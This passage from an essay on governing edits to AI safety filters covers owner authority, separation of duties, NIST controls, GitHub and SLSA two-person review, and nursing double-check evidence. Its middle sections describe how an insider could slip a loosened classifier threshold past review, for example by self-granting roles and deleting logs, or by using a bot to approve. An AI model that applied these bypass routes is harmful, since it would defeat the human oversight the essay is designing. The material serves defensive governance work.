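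The main reply is that owners are entitled to set product policy. A company gives its executives, not the engineer reviewing an edit, the job of deciding how much sexual content or political bluntness a chatbot should allow. A reviewer who could veto any policy would have a power that nobody had granted. Products can also reasonably differ. For example, xAI's public FAQ described an "Unhinged Mode" whose answers were meant to be offensive, so users could know what they were choosing.

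This reply works well for policies that an owner announces but badly for the February instruction, because someone who asked Grok about misinformation had no reason to suspect that it was discarding sources critical of its owner. Ownership also doesn't entitle anyone to break the law or a published commitment. The reviewer therefore has a narrower job, which is to check that an edit matches the company's declared policy, that someone has tested it, and that the record shows who asked for it. An executive has much less reason to object to a reviewer who can refuse an edit only on those grounds.

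An owner might also openly decide to weaken a filter against biological weapons. That edit might be lawful and match a newly declared policy, in which case the reviewer would lose the narrow grounds for refusing it. But the owner's right to run his own business is a poor justification for the risk to other people, many of whom never used the product. The only real check on such a decision has to come from outside the company.

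### What publication and outside oversight can add

Publication makes the legitimacy test practical, because an owner who must show an edit has to be willing to defend it. But publication is rare. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute compared in November 2025, only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading models. Anthropic also logged changes for its website and mobile apps, but not for its developer platform. Readers also need some assurance that the published prompt is the one running.

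Publishing prompts does not reveal thresholds or exemptions, where an indefensible edit would be easier to hide. Companies have good reasons not to publish exact thresholds or their customers' names, but they could still disclose when they loosened a filter for a given category of harm and who authorized it.

Outside bodies have mostly acted after the fact. More than three months after Meta announced new hate speech rules, the Oversight Board issued 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess the rules' effects and report on its progress every six months. Public anger has sometimes worked faster. In January 2026, after widespread criticism, xAI said it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. Legal pressure followed from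 prosecutors, whom a company's owner can't dismiss, although he can overrule its reviewers. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on February 3, in an investigation that Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*, describes as a shift from dialogue to criminal enforcement. In November two US attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the images, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

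The law also gives the reviewer some protection. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, from the employment firm BAM Law, explains that California bars employers from retaliating against staff who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, even if only internally. But this protection is slow. Kim filed his suit nine months after losing his job, and winning would bring him money without undoing any decision about Grok. A company that wants a reviewer's refusal to stop an edit before it takes effect could require board approval to dismiss a safety reviewer. That would restrain a hired executive more than a founder like Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace its directors.

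## Separation of duties

A reviewer's right to refuse an edit matters only if nobody can make the edit without the reviewer. Separation of duties is the broader principle behind that condition. Banks and armies practiced it long before they had computers, sometimes calling it "the two-man rule". In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri trace its first appearance in computer security to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder.

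### From two keys to the purchase order

Saltzer and Schroeder called the idea "separation of privilege". They credited Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. If different people hold the keys, a single accident, deception or breach of trust won't open the lock. For example, an engineer might mistype a threshold, obey a forged message from the boss, or take a bribe.

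In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson applied the principle to commercial fraud. Their example was a company buying goods, which takes four steps:

1. Order the goods and record the order.
2. Record the invoice and check it against the order.
3. Confirm that the goods have arrived and match the invoice.
4. Authorize the payment.

An employee who can do all four steps can invent an order and keep the money. If different people must create and approve orders, the fraud takes at least two people, which makes exposure more likely. Li and colleagues note that the company may not need four different people. It might let the person who places the order also record the invoice, as long as the whole task takes at least three people and nobody both orders and pays.

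Clark and Wilson paired separation of duties with what they called well-formed transactions, which are procedures that keep a computer's records consistent with one another. These procedures cannot establish whether the records match the physical world, such as whether a crate is in the warehouse. For that, Clark and Wilson relied on different people carrying out different steps, so that one person's false entry would conflict with another's honest entry.

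Software can check that a new safety threshold is a number between 0 and 1, but not whether the proposer's test report is honest. A reviewer who sees only that report has no independent evidence that the change is safe. Someone other than the proposer should therefore count how many harmful requests get through at the new setting.

Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing at random who performs an operation, so that conspirators could not count on being paired. If one of ten reviewers is corrupt, a bribed proposer has a 1 in 10 chance of drawing that reviewer. That chance rises quickly if the system lets the proposer withdraw the edit and draw another reviewer.

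### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

Most computer systems give permissions to roles, such as "proposer" or "approver", and then assign people to the roles. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) collects the different rules that people had called separation of duties. Static separation never lets one person belong to two conflicting roles. Dynamic separation lets a person belong to both but limits how they use them. It has several versions, which differ in how they treat an engineer, Alice, who wants to approve her own threshold edit.

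| Type | Rule | Can Alice approve her own edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody belongs to both roles | No, and as a proposer she can't approve anyone else's either |
| Simple dynamic | Nobody uses both roles at the same time | Yes, by switching roles |
| Object-based | Nobody acts twice on the same item | No, but she can approve Bob's |
| Operational | Nobody's roles together cover the whole task | Yes, if her roles don't let her deploy |
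| History-based | Nobody performs every step on the same item | Yes, if someone else deploys it |

Simon and Zurko considered static separation too rigid for real organizations, where people often have good reasons to do both jobs. The engineer who writes one filter's rules may be the best person to review a colleague's rules for another.

Simple dynamic separation has a worse problem. Li and colleagues point out that a person can do half the task under one role, log out, and log back in under the other role to finish it. They conclude that the rule does not enforce separation of duties at all.

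Simon and Zurko introduced history-based separation as the most flexible type. The system records who did what to which item, so Alice can propose one edit and approve another that Bob proposed. Sandhu's *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (1990) had already presented a mechanism he designed to use such a history, and stressed its similarity to the controls in paper-based systems.

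As the table shows, their definition only stops one person from performing *every* step. With three steps, Alice could propose and approve her own edit and leave Bob to deploy it. A company that wants a real review must also require the proposer and the approver to be different people. It must set the order of the steps too, since otherwise Bob could deploy the edit first and look for an approver afterward. Simon and Zurko call such steps order-dependent. If an edit needs two approvals, they can come in either order, but both must come before deployment.

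### How hard it is to check compliance

In Li and colleagues' general policy, a task requires *n* permissions and the company wants at least *k* people to take part, where *k* is at least 2 and no more than *n*. The company complies if no group of *k* − 1 people together holds all *n* permissions.

In their version of the purchasing example, *n* is 4 and *k* is 3. Alice belongs to Warehouse and Finance, so she can confirm deliveries and authorize payments. Bob belongs to Accounting and Quality, so he can record invoices and place orders. Neither holds all four permissions alone, but together they do, so two people can complete a purchase that should require at least three.

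Li and colleagues prove that checking a company's whole list of permissions against such policies is "coNP-complete". Anyone can quickly demonstrate a violation by naming the offending group. Showing that no such group exists may mean trying an enormous number of groups, and no known method is fast in every case.

The difficulty of the check depends mostly on *k*, the number of people the rule requires. For a two-person rule at a company with 500 employees, a program checks whether each employee holds every permission. A three-person rule requires checking 124,750 pairs, which is still easy. A six-person rule requires checking about 255 billion groups of five if the program tries them all. An AI company is likely to require two or three people for a filter edit, so this result should rarely matter in practice.

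Many companies declare certain roles mutually exclusive instead of checking groups of people. Their software rejects any assignment that would put one person in both roles. This is fast, but the company still has to determine whether the exclusions guarantee the policy however it assigns people in the future. Li and colleagues prove that determining this is also coNP-complete, even when the company excludes roles only in pairs and wants only to stop one person from acting alone.

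Problems can arise when several roles share a permission. In the purchasing example, both Engineering and Quality can place orders. If the company bars people from holding both the Finance and Engineering roles but forgets to do the same for Finance and Quality, someone with those two roles can order goods and pay for them. In practice, a company can check for such gaps by solving a standard logic problem, which existing programs usually do well. With a dozen roles, it could test all 4,096 combinations.

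Two other weaknesses matter more for safety settings. One is that a person can hold conflicting permissions at different times. Suppose Bob places an order, loses his permission to order, and then gains permission to authorize payments. He never holds both permissions at once, yet he can authorize payment for his own order. An engineer who proposes a looser filter and transfers to the review team the next day could likewise approve their own change. Li and colleagues suggest clearing unfinished tasks before taking a permission away, or keeping a history of those tasks.

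The other weakness is the model's assumption that having one permission never gives a person another, which is false for the power to grant access.

### Least privilege, dual authorization and split knowledge

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists separation of duties as AC-5 in its catalogue of security controls. As reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, the control requires an organization to identify and document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and to set up access permissions that support the division. According to the discussion in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the control's purpose is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", so two people who collude can still get around it.

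Least privilege limits each person to the permissions their job requires, but it doesn't limit what the job can include. If a company hires one engineer to write, approve and deploy filter edits, that engineer can hold all three permissions without violating least privilege. Separation of duties would require the company to divide the job among more than one person. Conversely, a company could separate duties by having different people propose and approve edits, but still violate least privilege by letting both read customer records that neither needs.

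Under dual authorization, AC-3(2) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a system will not execute a particular command or action without "the approval of two authorized individuals". Separation of duties lets each person act alone on one part of a task, while dual authorization requires two people to agree to the same act. An operations engineer in a system with separated duties might deploy whatever arrives, but dual authorization on the deploy command would require a second person to confirm it. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating dual authorization duties to make collusion harder, and to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety calls for an immediate response.

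Split knowledge divides a secret into shares held by different people. In one of the definitions in NIST's *split knowledge* glossary entry, a cryptographic key is divided into *n* shares. Any *k* of them can rebuild the key, while *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it except possibly its length. For example, if the secret is the digit 7, one person gets a random digit, say 4, and another gets 3. They recover the secret by adding their digits and keeping the last digit of the sum. Someone who knows only the 4 learns nothing about the secret, because the other share could be any digit. This method suits the master password of the account that controls the safety thresholds, but not the thresholds themselves, which many employees can know without harm.

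Under both AC-5 and AC-3(2), each organization decides which duties or actions the control covers. A company can therefore comply fully by applying them to payroll and database deletions, without including any safety filters.

### Six duties and a hidden path

For the hypothetical proposal to raise a classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.70, six duties affect whether the change is made and whether anyone can find out about it later. A company might assign them as follows.

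| Duty | In this example | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Write the edit | Product engineer |
| Approve | Examine the edit and the independent test results | Safety reviewer |
| Deploy | Put the approved version on the servers | Operations engineer |
| Edit the approval rules | Decide which files need whose approval | Platform administrator |
| Grant access | Add people to roles and remove them | Platform administrator |
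| Alter the log | Move or delete records of what people did | Platform administrator |

The top half of the table looks sound. An edit needs three permissions, each held by a different person, so no two people could complete it together. The split between writing and deploying also matches ordinary practice in software security. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for managing software supply chain risks, gives the example of not letting contracted developers move their own code into production.

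The platform administrator holds none of those three permissions, so a check of who can propose, approve and deploy would find nothing wrong. But the administrator can change the threshold alone:

1. She adds her own account to the proposer, approver and deployer roles.
2. She proposes the edit, approves it and deploys it.
3. She removes herself from the three roles.
4. She deletes the log entries for everything she has just done.

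A person could get around a ban on approving her own edits by creating a second account and approving them from there. Simon and Zurko recognized that one person may have several accounts, and that software cannot be guaranteed to link them all. Someone has to check the accounts against a source outside the system, such as the payroll.

Taking away her power to grant access would not be enough either, because she could still exempt the filter's file from approval. If the company deploys accepted edits automatically, any engineer who can propose an edit could then change the threshold alone. xAI never explained how someone got around its review of prompt changes in May 2025, but they could have used a method like one of these.

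To find such paths, a company has to count the permissions that people could acquire as well as those they hold. It starts with one person's permissions, adds any others that those would let the person obtain, and repeats until the list stops growing. The product engineer's list never grows beyond "propose", while the platform administrator's grows from three duties to all six. Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) noted that some access control models already allow for an administrator who is not fully trusted.

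The company can repair the arrangement with three changes:

- **Approval rules:** The platform administrator can still draft a new rule, but it takes effect only when the head of safety approves it.
- **Access:** A separate access administrator handles the roles. The system refuses any grant until the head of security approves it, and nobody can approve a grant to themselves.
- **Log:** The system sends its records to storage that neither administrator controls. Two members of the audit staff must agree before anyone moves or deletes a record.

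The last two changes follow NIST's guidance closely. The discussion of AC-5 recommends that the people who administer access should not also administer audits. An older control, reproduced in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records that the organization selects. The AC-5 discussion also warns that violations can span several systems. The same person may administer the code repository, the staff directory and the log storage, even if each system's list of administrators is sensible on its own.

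After the repair, no single person can change the threshold. The normal route requires three people, but the access administrator and the head of security could together give themselves the other roles and make the change, so the company effectively has a two-person rule. If it wants to require three people, it needs a third person to approve grants of access as well.

Someone also controls the settings of the system that enforces these rules. The company can require two people to approve any loosening of those settings, but the master account that owns the servers may still override everything. Splitting that account's password between two people removes the last way for one person to act alone, though it causes some delay when the company needs the account urgently.

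### Small teams and shared blame

The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* gives development, testing, administration, physical security, IT security and provisioning (setting up accounts and equipment) as examples of work for different individuals. Those examples alone would take six people, so a start-up with four engineers cannot fill all the roles. The developers of the leading models have the staff, but even they may have only a few qualified people available at 3 a.m.

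Under static separation, a company needs six people to have a backup for each of the proposer, the approver and the deployer. If it records who proposed each change and requires only that someone else approve it, three people are enough, and any two of them can make a change while the third is away.

Vendors have made similar compromises in commercial products. Nash and Poland examined a widely used device for protecting financial transactions, which required authorization from officers in two separate groups. A separate manager normally chose the day's officers, but according to Simon and Zurko, the documentation suggested that small companies could let the same people do both jobs. Nash and Poland considered the device's policy sensible even though it did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules.

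When one person must hold conflicting duties, organizations usually add a compensating control, which is a substitute safeguard against the same risk. NIST's catalogue includes some that a small team could use, such as limiting an account to certain hours and reporting unusual use. A founder who administers everything could also send the log to an account that only an outside director controls, and have the system alert the whole team whenever anyone loosens a filter.

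Most of these measures detect a bad edit only after it has taken effect. An immediate alert is therefore far better than a log that the director reads once a month, provided someone who receives the alert can reverse the edit. A small team can require a second person's review only for edits that loosen a filter and for changes to access.

The other objection is that separation spreads blame, so each person can blame the others when a change causes harm. Simon and Zurko describe its purpose as "spreading the responsibility and authority" for a task over several people, and critics could see that spreading as the problem. The engineer may test an edit less carefully because a reviewer will look at it. The reviewer may assume that the engineer tested it, and the operations engineer may assume that both did their jobs.

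A NIST control on dual authorization for system changes, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, calls for two people with the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organization approved, and it makes both accountable. The skill requirement rules out a reviewer who cannot read a classifier's test results. Accountability is harder to achieve through a rule, because two people who are both responsible for everything can still each rely on the other to check the change.

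A company can reduce that risk by making each person responsible for a different part of the change. The proposer is responsible for the accuracy of the stated reasons, the reviewer for deciding whether the extra misses at the higher threshold are acceptable, and the operations engineer for confirming that the servers run the version the reviewer approved. The log also needs to identify who made each decision. NIST warns that shared accounts reduce accountability. If three engineers all log in as "safety-admin", nobody can tell from the log whether two people approved an edit or one person approved it twice.

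## Two-person review and who counts as the second person

Even when the log identifies two different people, their agreement may not amount to a review, because one of them may be afraid to object or may not understand the edit. A valid two-person review has to meet five conditions:

- **Distinct person:** the reviewer is a different human being from the author, and the author doesn't control the reviewer's account.
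- **Authority to refuse:** the reviewer can stop the edit without risking their job.
- **Sight of the exact change:** the reviewer sees what will go live, instead of a summary of it.
- **Competence:** the reviewer can judge what the edit will do.
- **Approval that lapses:** if anyone alters the edit, the earlier approval no longer counts.

Dual authorization guarantees less than this, because any two authorized people can put a change through, whether or not the second has read anything. Google includes a control of this kind in the office software it sells to businesses. If one top-level administrator asks to turn off two-step verification, another must approve, and the system then makes the change automatically. According to Google Workspace's *Multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2024), the approver can open the request to see whom it affects and what the settings are before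 and after. That makes a real review possible, but the system can't ensure that the approver reads these details.

A committee often approves a plan, such as blocking fewer harmless biology questions, before anyone edits the configuration. Someone still has to check that the edit matches the plan. A review after release can find a bad edit, but by then the edit has already affected users.

### How a code repository enforces review

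SLSA's *Source* gives one of the most exact published versions of the rule. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines for protecting software from tampering. Its current version has four levels for managing source files, and the highest requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch before the change is made. A branch is one series of versions of the files, and a protected branch accepts changes only under set rules.

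A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes, so an AI reviewer doesn't count. A change by a trusted author needs approval from one other trusted person, while a change by anyone else, such as an outside contractor without that status, needs approval from two. Approval covers only the final version of a change in one context, so a threshold approved for a test service needs new approval before it goes to the public service. The system must also clearly show reviewers what accepting the change would do.

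A company can reach this level and still fall short of the five conditions. SLSA treats expert review as optional and lists three problems it does not currently address: two trusted people who collude, an author who disguises a bad change as a harmless one, and a reviewer who approves without looking. An early draft, SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, called two trusted persons a "proxy" for the intent of the software's producer. Some proxy is unavoidable because software that counts approvals can't measure how carefully reviewers read the change.

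On GitHub, the proposal to raise a threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 might go through these steps:

1. The engineer changes the number on a separate branch and opens a pull request to the protected one.
2. Automated tests run on the proposal.
3. A member of the safety team, which owns the file, compares the old and new versions and approves.
4. If the engineer edits the proposal again, GitHub cancels the approval and the reviewer has to look again.
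5. Once the tests have passed and the approval is current, someone merges the change.

The company has to turn on most of these protections itself. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the main settings, each of which leaves a gap.

| Setting | What it does | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Required reviews | Blocks a merge until enough people with write permission approve | The approvers may know nothing about safety |
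| Code owners | Requires approval from the file's designated owner | The company may name the wrong owner, or none |
| Dismissal of stale approvals | Cancels an approval when the proposed changes differ from what the reviewer saw | An edit to another file can alter the effect of this one |
| Limits on dismissing reviews | Lets only chosen people set aside a reviewer's refusal | Without it, anyone with write permission can do so if the reviewer is unavailable |
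| No bypassing | Applies the rules to administrators too | An administrator may be able to switch the rule off |

The tests in step 2 can also mislead a reviewer. GitHub counts a skipped test as meeting the requirement. Anyone with write permission can mark a test as passed, unless the company accepts results only from a particular app. An engineer could report success on a safety test that never ran.

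By default, the rules don't apply to administrators. Even when they do, a repository's administrator could remove a rule, push an edit and put the rule back. SLSA's early draft described a version of this workaround for which GitHub had no solution. SLSA now suggests setting the rules for the whole organization, so that one repository's administrators can't change them, and reviewing any changes to the rules. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* explains that anyone who can read a repository can view its active rulesets, a newer form of these protections, so ordinary staff can help check the rules.

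GitHub's *Repository rulesets user bypass and branch renaming* (2026) announced that companies could exempt a single account from a repository's rules without creating a team or role for it. This may be safer than exempting a team, because new team members don't inherit the exemption. But a long list of exempt individuals would still undermine the rules, so adding a name should require review.

None of this protects a threshold that staff change in a separate web console. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in a Google book on security and reliability, says that configuration is reviewed much less often than code. Engineers who would never release a program from an unreviewed copy might deploy a setting that way without hesitation.

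### Hard cases

An engineer who controls a bot with permission to approve changes can satisfy a two-person rule alone by having the bot approve their edit. This is harder to notice than an engineer using a second account of their own, but in neither case has another person reviewed the change. SLSA advises companies to track who can control such bots, and suggests barring bots from reviewing or requiring more human reviewers.

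One attacker might also control the accounts of two real employees. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues point out in *Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of the Google book, that coworkers usually use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several. For very risky operations, they suggest also requiring confirmation from a specially secured phone.

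A subordinate who reviews a manager's edit may be competent but have little power to refuse it. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may feel unable to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting reviewers refer an approval to a security team afterward, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals. These measures may deter a manager, but they come too late to stop the edit. When an edit loosens a safeguard, it would be better to bar anyone who reports to the person who made it from being the required reviewer.

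*Building a Culture of Security and Reliability* (Adkins, Valchev and colleagues) recommends written grounds for refusal, so that a refusal follows from a known policy and causes less resentment. It also says that nobody should be exempt from review because of seniority.

Two members of a product team who share a sales target can meet all five conditions. Suppose both will earn a bonus if complaints about blocked requests fall by half. The reviewer is a different person who can refuse, reads the edit and understands it, but has the same incentive as the author to see it approved. A reviewer from outside the team, however, may miss misuse that a teammate would catch. Barrett and colleagues, writing about who should audit emergency actions, note that teammates have the context to spot even well-disguised misuse, though they may be less objective.

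For edits that weaken a safeguard, a company should therefore add a sixth condition, that the reviewer gains nothing from approval. Safety staff are biased too, because they are more likely to be blamed for a harmful answer than for a needless refusal. If a product engineer wrote the edit and a safety specialist reviewed it, they would at least have different biases.

An engineer reviewing a new rule about virology may be able to check that the file is valid, but not whether its exceptions would allow dangerous help. Spradlin and colleagues say that a reviewer who doesn't understand a change and its implications should ask the author, because otherwise review can turn into rubber-stamping. If the author's explanation isn't enough, the reviewer should pass the edit to someone else, an option that Adkins and colleagues say every reviewer needs. They also suggest an apprenticeship, in which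 an experienced reviewer checks the same changes as a new reviewer.

Edits made after approval are a risk even with a good reviewer. Suppose the safety reviewer approves a setting of 0.70 and the engineer then changes it to 0.90. If GitHub dismisses stale approvals, the reviewer has to approve again. A weaker option keeps the older approvals and requires only that someone other than the last editor approve the latest version. A product colleague could then approve 0.90 while the safety reviewer's approval of 0.70 still counted. GitHub calls dismissal the safer choice for companies worried about someone slipping unapproved content into an approved change.

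SLSA's early draft raised the question of whether repeated reviews would take too much time. They might for a change of several thousand lines, but rereading a one-line threshold edit takes a minute. Approval checks have also failed in less obvious ways. Before the changes announced in GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), the system could combine approvals from separate pull requests, so a change could enter a protected branch even though no single pull request had full approval.

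The hardest case is an edit that is safe alone but dangerous in combination with another. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and a line in the system prompt makes the model decline 80% of those. The model then gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests, which is below the company's limit of 5%.

| Edits in effect | Filter misses | Model answers | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
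| Neither | 5% | 20% of misses | 1% |
| Prompt line deleted | 5% | All misses | 5% |
| Threshold raised | 15% | 20% of misses | 3% |
| Both | 15% | All misses | 15% |

One reviewer tests the prompt edit, another tests the threshold edit, and each correctly finds that the rate is within the limit. Once both edits are live, the rate is three times the limit. Neither reviewer did anything wrong, because each of the five conditions concerns a single edit.

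Software can help by testing edits together. GitHub's "strict" option makes authors bring their branch up to date before merging. Its merge queue runs the required tests on each change combined with the latest version and any changes ahead of it in the queue. Either feature could catch the problem, but only if both edited settings are in the same repository and a required test measures harmful answers from the whole product.

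Very busy repositories sometimes merge approved changes in batches. According to SLSA, nobody can approve the combined version in advance, so it requires proof that the batch contains the approved changes and nothing else. This rules out adding an unapproved change, but the approved changes may still cause problems when combined.

### What the reviewer of a threshold change needs to see

A pull request that changes 0.50 to 0.70 shows the exact edit, but almost nothing about its effect. The reviewer needs an evidence packet, starting with test results for each category of harm. In the invented service from earlier, raising the threshold increased the misses from 500 to 1,500 a day. Those totals could conceal a breakdown like this one:

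| Category | Harmful requests per day | Missed at 0.50 | Missed at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful jokes | 7,000 | 380 (5%) | 700 (10%) |
| Fraud | 2,500 | 100 (4%) | 500 (20%) |
| Weapons | 500 | 20 (4%) | 300 (60%) |
| All | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 1,500 (15%) |

A reviewer who saw only the bottom row might accept the change, but the weapons row should lead a reviewer to reject it. If each attempt were independent, someone seeking help with a weapon would need fewer than two attempts on average, compared with 25 before the change.

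The packet should also give the number of test examples in each category. If the test set contains only 20 weapons requests and the classifier blocks them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

The rest of the packet can be short:

- **Affected users:** which products and customers the edit covers, how many requests they send, and whether they include children.
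- **Reason:** a link to the complaint or ticket behind the request. Barrett and colleagues favor structured references like these over free text, because software can check that the ticket is real and relevant.
- **Expiry date:** when the old threshold returns unless someone renews the change with fresh results.
- **Rollback plan:** the value to restore, who can restore it at any hour, and what measurement would make them do so.
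- **Related edits:** other recent or pending changes to the same safeguards, including the system prompt.

An expiry date suits an edit that answers a temporary problem, such as a flood of false alarms after a news event. For a permanent change, a date for repeating the tests makes more sense. Under a related NIST rule for configuration settings, CM-6, organizations set a documented baseline as restrictive as their operations allow, then identify, document and approve any deviation from it. If the baseline is 0.50, the proposer has to justify 0.70, and the reviewer doesn't have to prove it is dangerous.

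### When a safety specialist should review

A specialist should be the second person whenever an edit loosens protection against severe harm, exempts a customer from a filter, or changes the wording of a safety rule. A specialist should also review a change to a classifier's version, because the edit may show only one version number replacing another, and the reviewer needs to be able to interpret the test results. Another engineer can usually review a stricter threshold or a corrected spelling mistake.

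Prompt edits are harder to sort, as Anthropic's seemingly harmless limit on reply length showed. At a company with few specialists, sending them every prompt edit would create a long queue. A company could instead run safety tests on every edit and call in a specialist when the results get worse or the edit touches an instruction about refusals.

The person who makes an edit should not decide which review route it takes. Software can check whether an edit loosens a threshold, and code ownership rules can automatically send edits to certain files to the safety team. Exceptions for small edits are risky. SLSA gives the example of a company that exempts documentation files from review, so an attacker disguises a malicious program as documentation. Similarly, if a company let engineers raise a threshold by up to 0.05 without a specialist's review, four such edits would take it from 0.50 to 0.70.

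The specialist can ask for a narrower threshold change. If the classifier scores each category separately, the specialist could request 0.70 for hateful jokes alone and leave fraud and weapons at 0.50. The service would then miss 820 harmful requests a day instead of 1,500, though it would also spare fewer harmless ones. The engineer would have to rewrite the proposal, rerun the tests and get approval for the new version.

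## How much a second reviewer catches

A review can satisfy every rule about who reviews and what they see and still let a bad edit through. How many more faults the second person catches depends largely on whether the two people miss the same ones.

Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of faults and misses 30%. If a second, equally good reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, 9% of faults (30% of 30%) get past both. But if the second reviewer misses 80% of what the first missed, 24% get past both. People may also check less carefully when they know someone else will look. If that lowers the first reviewer's catch rate to 60%, and the second still misses 80% of what the first missed, the pair catches 68%, less than the 70% that one careful reviewer catches alone.

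| Arrangement | First reviewer misses | Second misses, of those | Pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 30% | – | 70% |
| Two, with unrelated misses | 30% | 30% | 91% |
| Two, with mostly the same misses | 30% | 80% | 76% |
| The same, and the first relaxes | 40% | 80% | 68% |

If the first reviewer misses a share *m* of the faults and the second misses a share *c* of those, the pair catches a share 1 − *m* × *c* of all the faults. In the last row, the second reviewer would have to catch a quarter of the remaining faults to bring the pair back to 70%. The first reviewer of a change to safety configuration is usually its author, who tests the edit before sending it to a colleague.

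Two reviewers who work independently can still miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to see. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer catches 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones. Each catches 70% overall, but together they catch about 85%, rather than the 91% they would catch if all faults were equally hard to see.

Different skills have the opposite effect. Suppose instead that half the faults are technical and half concern safety. An engineer catches 95% of the technical faults and 45% of the safety faults, while a safety specialist catches 95% of the safety faults and 45% of the technical ones. Each again catches 70% alone, but together they catch 97%. Their different skills are a better reason to pair them than any difference in overall ability.

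### Double-checking medicines

Much of the evidence on honest mistakes comes from nursing. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, each nurse checks the order, drug and dose without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, which makes the other more likely to see it. A pull request description usually primes the reviewer in the same way, because it explains the edit and its test results at the top.

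Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies that measured errors or how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. They rated three as good quality, and only two of those compared errors with and without a second check.

In one of the two studies, observers at a Finnish hospital recorded 1,058 doses. The odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked, but the checks weren't assigned at random, so other differences between the doses could explain part of the gap. The other was a randomized trial in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient and the researchers planted two errors. In the double-checking group, 33% caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% in the single-checking group. The sample was too small to settle much, and the two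 groups handled different drugs. The double-checking group used insulin, which nurses may handle more carefully whether or not a second check is required.

The larger trials have worse problems. In one, published in 1992 and covering 129,234 doses on three wards for elderly patients, the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. That is one fewer error for about every 1,160 doses, but the researchers relied on voluntary reports for some types of error. In another trial, with insulin, researchers counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-checking group and from medical records in the other group. People underreport their own mistakes, so this probably made double-checking look better than it was.

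Johanna Westbrook, who worked on the review, has since argued in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026) that hospitals should stop requiring double checks for everything. She draws on two studies by her team. In the first, published in 2021, observers at a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses carried one out for 36, or 1%. For about 93%, a second nurse checked, but only after the first had shared information.

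Mandatory checks made no significant difference. Observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. Both figures are high because any departure from hospital policy counted as an error. But only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so the comparison is imprecise. After adjustment for other factors, the results were compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher.

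Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses when the policy left it up to them. The error rate for these doses was lower, at 29 per 100 compared with 37. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because something looks doubtful gets a more attentive check than one who asks because the policy requires it. But since the nurses chose which doses to double-check, the study can't tell how much of the difference came from the check and how much from their choice of doses.

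The second study tested whether double-checking works when it really is independent, which could hardly be observed in the first. In a simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked medicines containing planted errors, alone and in pairs. The last column below, calculated from the single-checking results, shows what pairs would have caught if the two nurses' misses had been unrelated.

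| Nurses | Alone | In independent pairs | Pairs, if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, adding a second nurse produced about half the gain expected from simple arithmetic. Experienced nurses came close to the expected gain. Among less experienced nurses, a pair did slightly worse than one person, though the difference could easily be chance. Part of the explanation is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard at a shared task. The less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair.

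Some evidence suggests that hospitals lose little by dropping the rule. Westbrook cites a 2024 study of an American intensive care unit for children that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not rise. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organization, agrees that good studies are scarce, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* recommends using the checks judiciously. The two positions overlap, since Westbrook also wants nurses to ask for a second check when they judge that they need one.

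A second check can fail even when it covers the step that contains the mistake. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses' exchange had covered the incorrect step, but neither nurse recognized the mistake.

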